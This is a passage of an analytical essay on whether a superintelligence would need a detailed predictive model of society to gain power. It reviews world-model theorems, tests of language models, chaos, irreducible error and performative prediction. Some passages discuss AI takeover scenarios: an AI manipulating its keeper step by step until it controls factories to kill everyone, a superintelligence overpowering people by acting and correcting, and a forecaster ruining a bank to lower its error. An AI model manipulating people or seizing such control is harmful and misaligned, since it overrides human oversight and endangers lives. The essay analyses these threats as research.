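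A baker who cares only about having flour tomorrow needs to know only that ordering gives a better chance than waiting. He would order whether the chances were 0.95 and 0.60 or 0.51 and 0.50. Similarly, a system that chooses whichever advert a visitor is most likely to click on now could do that very well without modelling how the adverts change the visitor's habits over a year. Such a system could have a large effect on a society without having a model of that effect.

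### Tests in small worlds

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more capable agents, and repeated the training ten times. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's requirement of reliability at every goal. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the depth of the goals the agents could handle. The theorem's requirement may therefore be stricter than necessary, at least in a world this small.

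*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of agents that have no separate world model. Such an agent learns a value for each action in each state, which estimates how much reward will follow. With a single goal, these values may reveal little about the world. In a maze with one exit, for example, the value of a square depends only on its distance from the exit, so two squares equally far away have the same value. If the agent also learns to reach other places, the values for those goals usually distinguish the two squares.

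Letcher and colleagues' method searches for a transition function that is consistent with all the agent's values. They proved that in a finite environment with no randomness, one goal is generally enough to identify the true function if its rewards vary enough between states. With randomness, the proof requires at least as many goals as there are states. A society has far too many states to meet that requirement, but the experiments often needed far fewer goals. In one experiment, they trained a simulated robot arm to reach positions, using just four goals. They then extracted its implicit model and used it to plan movements at particular speeds, a task the arm had never trained for, and the plans were close to optimal. Across agents, the rank correlation between performance and the accuracy of the implicit model was 0.98.

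The robot arm's model included more than its goals required. If the same happened with social tasks, a system trained to fill hospital shifts might learn a lot about childcare, commuting and second jobs. Designers can also deliberately build systems that acquire a world model as they learn. Zhu describes how one system can learn to model the world and act in it without using a separate model for each.

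### Agents that see only part of the world

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and agents that don't see the full state.

Random choices make the recovered model less accurate. With *P* = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101, the original theorem limits the error to about 0.075, while the new one allows about 0.12. The failure rate also has to be below one half. An agent that chose between the low and high bets by tossing a coin would win half the time on average, which is always at least half as good as the best choice, but no model could be recovered from its behaviour.

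The result for partial observation is odder, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals in the proof have no time limit, so the agent can achieve them by wandering at random until it has completed enough trials. It needs knowledge only for its first decision, when it chooses between the two bets. The goals also refer to the true states, which the agent never sees, so it can achieve a goal without noticing.

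Cifuentes says that an agent could be optimal without knowing the true probabilities if its goals referred to what it observes. The result might also fail if slow success counted for less than fast success. Both conditions are normal in social life. The council in the fuel example would judge its policy by the queues, not by what drivers believe, and would want the queues to clear this week. The extension therefore gives little reason to think that a system judged by sales, votes or prices must have an accurate model of the beliefs behind them.

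Cifuentes also shows that simpler choices can reveal a probability. The agent chooses between betting that an event will happen on the next trial and betting that it won't happen on any of the next *s* trials. If the true chance is 10%, a perfect agent prefers the second bet when *s* is 21 and the first when *s* is 22, which implies that the chance is between 9.9% and 10.3%. But if the true chance is 0.1%, the agent doesn't switch until *s* is about 6,900, so determining the probability of a rare event still requires very long goals.

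### Which conditions a society breaks

A society has an enormous number of states, and it cannot return to many of them. The dead cannot be brought back, and a town whose only factory has closed may never get another. The rules also change as governments pass laws and people learn. A driver who has once found the filling station empty will fill up earlier the next time there is a rumour of a shortage.

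The proof assumes that the rules are fixed and that the town returns to the same state over and over. These conditions are hard to satisfy together in any place where people remember what happened. If the state of the town includes the drivers' memories, the rules might stay the same while the memories change. But memories accumulate, so the town would never be in the same state twice.

When conditions change, an agent also needs causal knowledge that the theorem doesn't guarantee. Richens and colleagues combine their result with earlier work to show that an agent can be optimal at every goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. Suppose long queues and rumours of a fuel shortage tend to appear on the same days. An agent planning under the usual conditions may only need to know how often they occur together. But if the council hides the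 queues from the road, it matters which was causing the other.

The basic reasoning still applies wherever similar situations recur under stable rules, as when a supermarket orders bread every day or a card company checks millions of payments. A system that reliably made long chains of good decisions in such areas would need good information about what its decisions lead to. The argument is much weaker for the fall of a government, which happens once, in circumstances that do not recur.

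In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason to expect this unevenness. They prove that if a less than optimal agent acts deterministically on the current state alone, its failure rate will exceed any fixed limit below 100% on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore examine one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition. With *P* = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and *n* = 51, their method limits the error to about 0.043, compared with 0.105 in the original theorem. But the part of the error that comes from δ doesn't shrink as the goals get longer, so the original bound is better at very large depths.

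In their picture, an agent's success often depends on a few bottlenecks, such as logging in to a website, choosing the right version of a product and submitting the order. An agent can be completely wrong about transitions that its successful plans never use. But their procedure for certifying that the agent is right about a particular transition requires the true probability as an input, so it is of little help for most of a society, where nobody knows that probability.

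These results favour a large collection of partial models over a comprehensive one. They don't settle whether modelling or acting comes first. The agents in the 20-state experiment learned from records of random behaviour before anyone tested them on goals, so they built their models first and acted afterwards. The theorem implies that an agent that acts well at long tasks must have a model, but the agent could have got that model by reading.

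Richens and colleagues give a reason to doubt that reading would be enough. Openness, complexity, limited data and confounding (hidden factors that affect both a supposed cause and its effect) make the real world hard to model. They argue that when an agent can't feasibly learn a good model in advance, it will have to learn as it goes, and the speed at which it can interact with the world will limit its progress. A system could read about a new kind of currency in seconds but might have to wait months to see how people used it.

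### Early tests of language models

Language models are the best available test of what a system can learn from records, because they learn to predict text before anyone uses them to act. In an early example from 2022, researchers recovered the state of the board from Othello-GPT, a model trained on Othello games. By 2024, researchers had done the same with models trained on chess games, and Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had found that models trained on ordinary text contained information about where places are and when events happened.

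In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on taxi routes in Manhattan. It nearly always gave valid directions, but the street map implied by its answers included streets that don't exist, and its directions often failed when the researchers forced detours. Being good at predicting what usually comes next could therefore hide serious gaps in a model's picture of the world. Later studies have tried to measure those gaps.

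### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that predict a system well have also learned the structure behind it. They gave each trained model a small new task that would be easy for anything that had learned the structure, then looked at how the model filled in the missing answers.

They trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting stars. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, and it could continue an orbit for a hundred steps with little error. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, showing it 1% of the correct answers for our solar system. Under Newton's law, this force depends only on the masses of the planet and the sun and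 the distance between them.

The predictions were poor. In a larger version of the experiment, Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described the model's answers. They found a different nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. A comparison method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

They also tested models trained on Othello. They gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1, showed the model 100 examples and checked how it labelled other sequences of moves. A model that has learned the board should give the same label to two sequences that lead to the same position, and should often give different labels to sequences that lead to different positions. On scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on the first test and 0.62 on the second. A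 transformer with no training on the game scored 0.71 and 0.84.

The trained transformer had still learned something about the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained both versions to judge which colour had more tiles, the one already trained on the game was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the other. But its knowledge seems to have been tied to its original task. It tended to treat different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves, and when it had to reconstruct a board, it often got the tiles wrong but the legal moves right.

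The filling-station rumour is a social version of this problem. Training a model only to predict the next hour's sales would do little to make it distinguish the morning when the rumour starts from any other morning.

These results are compatible with the theorem, which doesn't apply to a network trained to predict the next position of a planet because such a network has not been shown to achieve many long goals. It is closer to the short-sighted baker. The networks in the main experiments were also small and specialised. Vafa and colleagues briefly tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading models in mid-2025. They gave each model 450 positions from each of five simulated solar systems, with the size of the force for ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. Each model's predictions for the rest were mostly poor. This is weak evidence about current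 models, because they are much stronger and the tested models had only the prompt to learn from.

### Forcing illegal chess moves

Researchers can also search directly for gaps in a model. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, did this with 24 small chess models of 86 million parameters each, which they trained on six collections of games using four methods. The models trained on the most data looked excellent on ordinary tests, where 99.75% to 99.98% of their moves were legal.

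The researchers then had a program play White against each model. The program chose legal moves to maximize the chance that the model would reply with an illegal one. It succeeded against all 24 models. It forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a model trained on ten million random games, and in about 39% against a model trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess.

Part of the Lichess model's apparent strength came from staying in familiar positions. When each game began with 60 random moves, the program got the model to make at least one illegal move in 86% of games. Because one illegal move is enough for a game to count, these figures are consistent with a model that gets nearly all its moves right. But they are far too high for a model that has learned the rules of chess, which are the same in unfamiliar positions as in familiar ones.

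Balogh and Jelasity also found that the board a simple classifier recovers from a model's internal activity may have little to do with the moves the model chooses. One of their attacks chose moves that made the recovered board as wrong as possible, and it was among the weakest attacks. When it did cause the Lichess model to make an illegal move, that move was also illegal on the recovered board about 80% of the time. In those cases, the model contained the information needed to avoid the mistake but did not use it. This is a reason for caution about the earlier studies that found boards and maps in models' internal activity.

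Chess is a favourable case for the models because its rules are few and never change. A society also contains people who may deliberately look for a system's weak points, as this program did. For example, a tax authority with a good model of ordinary taxpayers may do badly against the few who study how it selects returns to audit.

### Predicting what an action will do

The studies of orbits and chess used networks trained to continue sequences. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested language models more directly as world models. They gave the models the history of an interaction and the latest action, and had them predict what would happen next. The five text environments were a household, a set of school science experiments, a text adventure, an online shop and a collection of software tools.

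They compared general-purpose models, which saw at most three examples, with much smaller models that they had trained on tens of thousands of interactions. The table shows how often one model of each kind predicted the next state exactly.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Household | 77% | 99.9% |
| Science experiments | 73% | 98.6% |
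| Text adventure | 49% | 71% |
| Online shop | 57% | 79% |
| Software tools | 0% | 49% |

The larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, already had much of the knowledge needed for the household and the science experiments, though nobody had trained it on those environments for this study. The comparison is a little unfair to it, because predictions had to match the exact wording, and the smaller models had seen far more examples of that wording. It also dates from 2025, and current models would probably do better. The smaller models needed about 20,000 recorded interactions for the household, the science experiments and the text adventure, and about 70,000 for the online shop. Their accuracy on the software tools was still rising at 160,000.

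A model that predicts single steps correctly can still go wrong over a long plan, so Li and colleagues had AI agents plan inside the trained model and then repeated the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of these plans by the agents' success rate when working directly in the real environment. A ratio of 1 means the two rates were equal. The ratio averaged 0.96 for the household, 0.91 for the science experiments and 0.92 for the text adventure, but only 0.67 for the online shop.

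The main difficulty in the shop was predicting what a search would return. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, the ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. A small amount of fresh information made up for most of the model's errors. This suggests that a system with a mediocre model and constant access to the world could often do as well as one with a much better model and no access.

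The trained models were useful even with their errors. In the shop, an agent can't undo a purchase, so Li and colleagues let agents check the likely result before buying. With up to two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose only from 61% to 62%. With up to 50, GPT-4-turbo's rate fell back to 26%, probably because the repeated checks changed how it behaved.

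Even the shop is much simpler than a real market. Its prices don't change in response to what the agent buys, and no rival copies the agent's strategy.

The models' reliability also depended on whose behaviour they had learned from. When Li and colleagues trained one only on GPT-4o's science experiments, it was unreliable for a weaker agent, GPT-4o-mini, which made different kinds of mistakes and had a ratio of 0.49. Training on the same number of examples from four different agents, none of them GPT-4o-mini, raised that ratio to 0.81. Historical records have a similar limitation. They show what happened when people with ordinary abilities acted in ordinary ways, but a superintelligence might want to do things that nobody in the records had tried.

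## The view that no mind could predict a society in detail

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and for which "nothing would be uncertain". Heninger and Johnson (2023) quote this passage in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. They disagree with Laplace, arguing that some predictions would be impossible even for a mind with unlimited computing power.

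If that is true of societies, no system could build a model that predicted one in detail, whether it tried to do so before acting or while learning to act. There are separate arguments for this conclusion from chaos, irreducible error and reflexivity.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In a chaotic system, a small uncertainty about the present grows exponentially. Heninger (2023) works through a simple case in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. Three round disks, each 2 cm in radius, stand in a triangle with gaps of 5 cm between them. The table is flat and frictionless, so the ball travels in straight lines, and it reflects off the disks as light does off a mirror. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

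If the shot is off by a tiny distance *d*, the ball hits the first disk at a slightly different point, where the curved surface faces a slightly different way. The difference in angle is at least *d*/*R*, where *R* is the disk's radius. Reflection doubles it, so the real path and the intended path separate at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R*. When the ball has crossed the gap *L* to the next disk, the two paths are at least 2*dL*/*R* apart. With these measurements, that is 5*d*, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

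| Uncertainty about the ball's position at the start | Bounces until it exceeds a disk's radius |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres (about a hair's width) | 4 |
| 1 micrometre | 7 |
| 1 nanometre | 11 |
| 0.1 nanometres (about an atom's width) | 12 |

After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the width of an atom has grown to 2.4 cm, and the player can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Predicting each further bounce requires five times the precision. Measuring to within an atom's width instead of a hair's width is a million times more precise, but it lets the player predict only eight more bounces.

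Heninger argues from Heisenberg's uncertainty principle that nobody could place the ball more precisely than this. The principle would actually allow much finer precision for something as heavy as a steel ball. But the uncertainty grows exponentially, so even at the quantum limit the player would lose track of the ball after twenty-odd bounces.

More intelligence doesn't help either, because the calculation is already easy. Anyone who knew the starting point perfectly could trace the path with a straightedge and compass.

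The weather is the standard natural example of a chaotic system. According to Heninger and Johnson, simulations of the atmosphere have steadily improved for forecasts a few days ahead, but after about ten days they do worse than the historical averages for the place and season. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is otherwise optimistic about what very powerful AI could do, but in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he thinks it could predict a chaotic system "only marginally further ahead" than today's people and computers. He also suspects that an economy is a bit like a chaotic system.

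### Chaos in brains and societies

Nobody has worked out how fast uncertainty grows in a society, which is harder to measure than the disks on a pinball table. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) reports that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, and that where they do, even the best possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second. But they can also behave non-chaotically, and in recordings of a whole brain it is hard to tell chaos from noise. Even if neurons are chaotic, some behaviour is still predictable, such as most people going to work on Monday.

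Births introduce small differences into every society. Which sperm reaches an egg depends on minute physical details, so no forecaster could know the genes of children not yet conceived. A forecast for the next century would therefore be hopeless if it depended on the temperament of one future leader, but a forecast of how many children will start school in ten years might still be quite good.

Chaos is therefore most damaging to plans that depend on long chains of particular events. AI Impacts gives the example of an AI that says something to its keeper, who uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person, and so on through a sequence that no human could follow, until the AI has the factories it needs to kill everyone. Somewhere in such a chain, the outcome would depend on something no intelligence could predict.

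Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, apply the same reasoning to strategy. They think better analysis helps a lot with tasks that can be judged once they are finished, such as designing a bridge, but much less with plans that take years and involve many people. Past some horizon, they argue, even a very sophisticated planner can do no better than simple rules of thumb. They doubt that a company with an AI chief executive would have a large advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

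Barak and Edelman's evidence includes cognitive test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while those who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 above. The company heads nevertheless earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that intelligence matters less in jobs with long time horizons.

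The data support other readings. As AI Impacts points out, companies may accept a somewhat lower score in return for charisma or other skills. In the same table, the heads of larger companies scored higher than the heads of smaller ones, which would be odd if intelligence stopped mattering as decisions got bigger. Differences between Swedish men are also weak evidence about a system far outside the human range.

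### Steering what cannot be predicted

The best reply to the argument from chaos is that the mathematics is correct but doesn't rule out effective long-term action. If it did, it would rule it out for people too, yet they farm, fly and build cities without being able to predict the weather a month ahead. To show that a superintelligence would have little advantage over people, one would have to show that people have already found most of the regularities in the world that are worth finding, and nothing in chaos theory implies that they have.

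Sotala argues in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that forecasting, too, may have a real limit that is far above human performance. His evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that identified "superforecasters", people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts of world events. They were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away. Ordinary forecasters were therefore not at the limit, though the result doesn't show how much further anyone could go.

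Chaos is also less of an obstacle to someone who can keep intervening. Suppose a pinball player could measure the ball and nudge it back on course after every third bounce. The error would grow only 125-fold between corrections, so a precision of 0.1 millimetres would keep the error to about 12.5 millimetres throughout the game. Keeping it that small over twelve bounces without corrections would require a million times that precision. Engineers can similarly hold a chaotic double pendulum upright by vibrating it rapidly.

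Heninger describes how expert pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. This lets them avoid the part of the table where they can't predict what will happen. Similarly, a government that keeps large grain reserves doesn't need to know which harvest will fail.

These methods work only if the controller can keep intervening. The player has to be able to touch the ball, and someone trying to control the weather by seeding clouds would have to adjust the seeding every day. So chaos is a strong objection to a plan that a system works out completely in advance and then leaves to run, but a weak objection to a system that can watch what happens and make corrections.

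### Errors that nobody can remove

Some predictions fail even without chaos, because the outcome depends on chance or on information the forecaster can't get. Irreducible error is the part of a prediction's error that would remain even if the best possible forecaster used all the information anyone could get.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make this view central to their case against superintelligence. They argue that computers beat people at chess because chess rewards very fast calculation, which few real tasks do. In many other areas, they expect the irreducible error to be high and people to be close to the lowest error possible already. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events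 such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the prediction needs to be more precise. People have well-known minor weaknesses, such as giving probabilities that don't match how often things happen, and it is unclear how large an AI's advantage from avoiding these would have to be to count as meaningful. Contests between AI systems and superforecasters can test the prediction directly.

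The argument is that much of the error in predicting a society cannot be removed, and that people have already removed most of the rest. Research on predicting how individual lives turn out is relevant to both claims.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known study of this kind is the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues ran in 2017 and reported in 2020. They used a survey that had followed more than 4,200 American families since the birth of a child. Entrants received data on each child up to age 9 and had to predict six outcomes at age 15: school grades, perseverance, material hardship, eviction, a caregiver's lay-off and a caregiver's job training. The organisers kept some families' outcomes hidden and used them to score the entries.

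A score of 1 meant perfect prediction, and 0 meant no better than giving everyone the average. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists best scores of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for lay-offs. A regression with four variables chosen by an expert did nearly as well. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes that scores for different outcomes are hard to compare because some outcomes are much rarer than others. But none of the 160 teams, whose methods ranged from simple regressions to complex machine learning, came close to predicting any of the six outcomes accurately.

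The prediction errors have several possible causes. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) emphasises the long gap between the last data and the outcomes, during which many shocks went unrecorded. Data collected when a child is nine can't include a factory closure when she is thirteen. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues looked for causes in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) by interviewing 40 families from a decades-long study. The sample used to train the models was also small for machine learning, so some of the error may have come from having too few examples.

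The six outcomes might also have been unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, tested this by predicting 484 outcomes from the same survey. They used more than 15,000 variables and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median score was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than the average.

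A few outcomes were much more predictable. Whether the child's biological parents were married scored 0.63, height 0.62 and household income 0.53. But for the median outcome, complicated models improved on a model with a single variable by just 0.01. Even for height, where complicated models had seemed to help more, Cantrell and colleagues matched the winning model with one that used only the child's sex and height percentile at age nine.

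Broad measures, such as a scale combining 11 kinds of hardship, had a median score of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes. Combining individual events cancels out some of the chance in them, but most of the error remained here.

Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and only about 2,100 families, half of those available. They did not test newer methods such as language models.

### Predicting who will have a child

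Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, report on a challenge where some of these excuses did not apply. The 147 researchers who took part in 2024 tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to 2020. Some used a detailed survey, and others used government registers covering the whole population's income, education, housing, family and social networks.

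The main score, F1, is high only if a model finds most of the people who had a child and is usually right when it predicts one. A perfect model scores 1.

| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training data with known outcomes | 987 | about 4 million |
| Best F1 score | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Share of actual parents whom the best model found | 66% | 64% |
| Share of its predicted parents who had a child | 91% | 55% |
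| Estimated ceiling for F1 | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.88 to 0.96 |

The small survey did at least as well as the enormous registers. Births were more common in the survey sample, which inflates its score, but Sivak and colleagues still got 0.63 after correcting for this. The survey's main advantage was that it included a question about whether people intended to have children. A model using only their answers to that question scored 0.64.

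More data of the same kind would not have helped much. The best register model improved very little when trained on more than about 100,000 people. A transformer trained on life histories and a language model fine-tuned on them both scored 0.57, slightly below an older technique based on decision trees. Both date from 2024, so newer models might do better.

The ceilings come from a simulation in which Sivak and colleagues assumed that a forecaster knew everyone's age, partner status and intentions, and that everyone acted on those intentions. They left to chance only how long couples took to conceive, whether pregnancies survived, and whether contraception failed. Even this forecaster would make mistakes, which is good evidence that irreducible error exists.

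The best models still performed well below the ceiling. Some of the gap must come from kinds of chance that the simulation ignored, such as job losses and breakups, and some may come from information that existed but wasn't available to any model. Nobody knows how much each contributes, so the study supports the claim that births are partly unpredictable, but not the claim that today's predictions are near the limit.

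### Why being near the limit may not be enough

Irreducible error depends on the information available. A questionnaire could show what people intended, which the Dutch registers couldn't. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) used language models to analyse essays by people born in Britain in 1958, and predicted their cognitive ability and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better. The study covered one group of people in one country, and cognitive ability is more stable than events such as lay-offs. But the essays evidently contained information that an ordinary table of survey answers would miss. A system that could read everything people write, and ask them questions, would face less irreducible error than the teams in 2017 did.

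Another reply works even if people are close to the limit. Suppose that, on all the evidence anyone could get, one candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election. Forecasters often measure error by squaring the difference between the forecast and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. A perfect forecaster says 70% and has an expected error of 0.21, while a trained human who says 60% has an expected error of 0.22. About 95% of the human's error is irreducible, so by this measure the human is very near the limit.

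Now suppose the human sells contracts for 60 cents each that pay €1 if the candidate wins. Each is worth 70 cents on average, so a buyer who knows the true probability makes an average profit of about 17%. The buyer would lose money on 30% of such elections but would almost certainly become rich over thousands of separate bets, so a difference that looks trivial in a forecasting contest can matter a lot to anyone who acts on forecasts often.

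Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about how accurately AI can forecast elections and still be wrong about the power it could gain from forecasting. A small improvement in accuracy can help a system a great deal if it makes millions of decisions, but much less if it needs a particular result in one election.

### People who react to forecasts

Unlike storms, people often react to forecasts about them. In *Wirtschaftsprognose* (1928), the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this made economic forecasting impossible in principle. If a trusted forecaster announces a slump, businesses will cut their orders or rush to sell, which changes the economy that the forecaster studied. A corrected forecast would change their behaviour again.

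Morgenstern used the example of Sherlock Holmes, who is fleeing by train from his enemy Moriarty, to illustrate the problem. Holmes can stay on to Dover, where he can catch a boat, or get off at Canterbury. If Moriarty expects him to go to Dover, Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But if Moriarty foresees that, Holmes should go to Dover after all, and the reasoning never ends.

Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he describes a forecast that share prices will rise for three days and then fall. On the third day, everyone who believes the forecast sells, so prices fall a day early. Patterns in real markets tend to disappear even without a public forecast, because traders who find a pattern trade on it. AI Impacts suggests that this makes markets "anti-inductive" and not merely chaotic.

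A new policy can have the same effect as a forecast. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships in past data may stop holding when a government bases policy on them. Suppose people have long expected 2% inflation, and unemployment fell from 6% to 4% in years when inflation reached 5%. A government might conclude that it can keep unemployment at 4% by accepting 5% inflation permanently. But if unemployment fell because the inflation was a surprise, it will return to 6% once workers and firms expect 5% inflation and build it into wages and prices.

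The baker's neighbour had this problem, because the 88% figure was reliable only while the baker kept ordering flour at the same rate. Lucas proposed modelling how people form expectations and make decisions, hoping these processes would stay the same when the policy changed. Modelling them is harder, and people's preferences can change too, but neither difficulty makes prediction impossible.

### Forecasts that come true

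Two papers from 1954 showed that Morgenstern had overstated his case. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* both proved that a forecaster can often allow for the public's reaction to a forecast and publish one that still comes true.

Suppose commuters can cross a river by bridge or by ferry, and a newspaper publishes a forecast *p* of the share who will take the bridge. If the forecast were zero, 80% of commuters would take the bridge. Each extra ten percentage points in the forecast deters another 5% of all commuters, who don't want to sit in traffic. The share who take the bridge is therefore 0.8 − 0.5*p*.

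| Published forecast | Share who take the bridge |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.533 | 0.533 |

To find the forecast that comes true, the newspaper solves *p* = 0.8 − 0.5*p*. That gives 1.5*p* = 0.8, so *p* is about 0.533. Mathematicians call this a fixed point, because the public's reaction to the forecast produces the same number.

A fixed point always exists if the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in behaviour. The outcome can't be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1, so for some forecast from 0 to 1 the outcome must equal the forecast. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts of many quantities, provided each stays within limits.

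If people's response to a forecast jumps at some value, there may be no fixed point, meaning no forecast that stays true once it is published. Suppose the ferry company puts on extra boats whenever the newspaper forecasts that 50% or more of commuters will take the bridge. Then 80% take the bridge if the forecast is below 50%, and 30% take it otherwise. Every forecast below 50% is too low and every forecast of 50% or more is too high, so the newspaper can't publish a true one.

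Holmes and Moriarty also react in jumps, since each either gets off the train or stays on. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Morgenstern solved the problem by letting both men choose at random. With the payoffs they assumed, Holmes should get off at Canterbury with a probability of 60%, and Moriarty should go on to Dover with a probability of 60%. Neither man can then gain by knowing the other's probabilities. Similarly, if someone decides by rolling a die that a superintelligence can't observe or influence, the superintelligence can't predict the decision any better than anyone else can.

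The 1954 results prove that a true public forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. Suppose the newspaper wrongly believes that each ten-point rise in the forecast deters only 3% of commuters from taking the bridge. It will publish a forecast of 61.5%, and only 49% will take the bridge. To do better, it needs to know how people would react to forecasts it has never published. Historical records may contain little evidence for this kind of what-if prediction.

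### What performative prediction adds

Most forecasters don't know how people will react to a forecast and can't solve an equation to find out. They publish one, see what happens and adjust. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this process in machine learning, where a model's predictions can change the data that its designers later use to retrain it. A bank's credit scores, for example, affect the interest rates people pay and therefore how many of them default.

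The table above shows how retraining might go. A newspaper that starts with a forecast of 0.80 sees an outcome of 0.40, publishes that next time, sees 0.60, and so on. Each error is half the size of the one before, so the forecasts settle at 0.533. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the predictions. How weak the response must be depends on how the model's designers measure error. For squared error in the bridge example, retraining converges if each extra ten points in the forecast changes the outcome by less than ten points.

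If people react more strongly, retraining can move the forecast further from the true one. Suppose the share who take the bridge is 1.2 − 1.2*p*, or 1 where that formula gives more than 1. The true forecast is then 0.545. A newspaper that starts by forecasting 0.50 will see shares of 0.60, then 0.48, then 0.62 as it retrains, with the swings growing until it alternates between forecasting an empty bridge and a full one.

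Perdomo and colleagues also distinguish a stable prediction from an optimal one. A stable prediction is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining would not change it. An optimal prediction has the lowest error once its own effects are counted, and the two can be very different. Suppose that when an official forecaster announces a probability *p* that a bank will fail, the true probability becomes 0.1 + 0.8*p*, because the announcement frightens depositors. The stable forecast is 50%. A forecaster who announces it is honest and correct, but the expected squared error is 0.25. Announcing 0% instead lowers the true probability to 10% and the expected error to 0.10. Announcing 100% makes failure 90% likely and also gives an error of 0.10.

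A forecaster whose only aim was a low error would therefore want either to calm the depositors or to ruin the bank, and would have no reason to care which. People's reactions, which Morgenstern saw as an obstacle to prediction, can make a society easier to predict for a forecaster who uses them, although they can make it harder for one who ignores them. Using them takes influence as well as knowledge, because a forecaster whom nobody believed could not change the bank's chances.

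### Why secrecy only postpones the problem

A forecaster can avoid the public's reaction by keeping the forecast secret, as Asimov's psychohistorians did. In the bridge example, a ferry company that privately forecast 80% for the bridge would be right, as long as it did not act on the forecast.

But a forecast that never changes a decision is useless, like the one in the grain farmer study that was right only 60% of the time. If the ferry company uses its forecast to cut fares, some commuters will switch, and the 80% figure will be wrong. If a trader secretly predicts a bad harvest and buys wheat, the price will rise. Other traders may then guess the reason, bakers may stock up and farmers elsewhere may plant more, all reacting to a forecast they haven't seen.

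A small purchase in a large market may change almost nothing, so secrecy can work well for someone acting on a small scale. A superintelligence that wanted to redirect a large part of an economy could not rely on secrecy. It would have to predict how people would respond to its actions, including people who suspected what it was doing and tried to mislead it.

A superintelligence would also have to predict itself. Popper argued that the course of history depends on the growth of knowledge, and that no predictor, human or machine, can know what it will discover later, because knowing it would mean having already discovered it. A superintelligence might foresee much of what human scientists were about to find. But Popper's argument would apply to its forecasts of a society once its own discoveries, or those of rival systems of similar ability, became a main cause of what happened there.

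## The view that a full model is not needed

The mapping view and the view that nobody can predict a society both rest on the assumption that a system's power over a society depends on how well it can predict that society. A fourth view is that this assumption overrates prediction, because an agent can steer something with only a rough model of it, as long as the agent keeps checking the results and correcting its course.

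On this view, a superintelligence would alternate between learning and acting instead of modelling society first. It would therefore have little reason to complete its model, though a complete model may be possible. It could still overpower people without one if it saw the results of its actions quickly and had the means to respond.

### The world as its own best model

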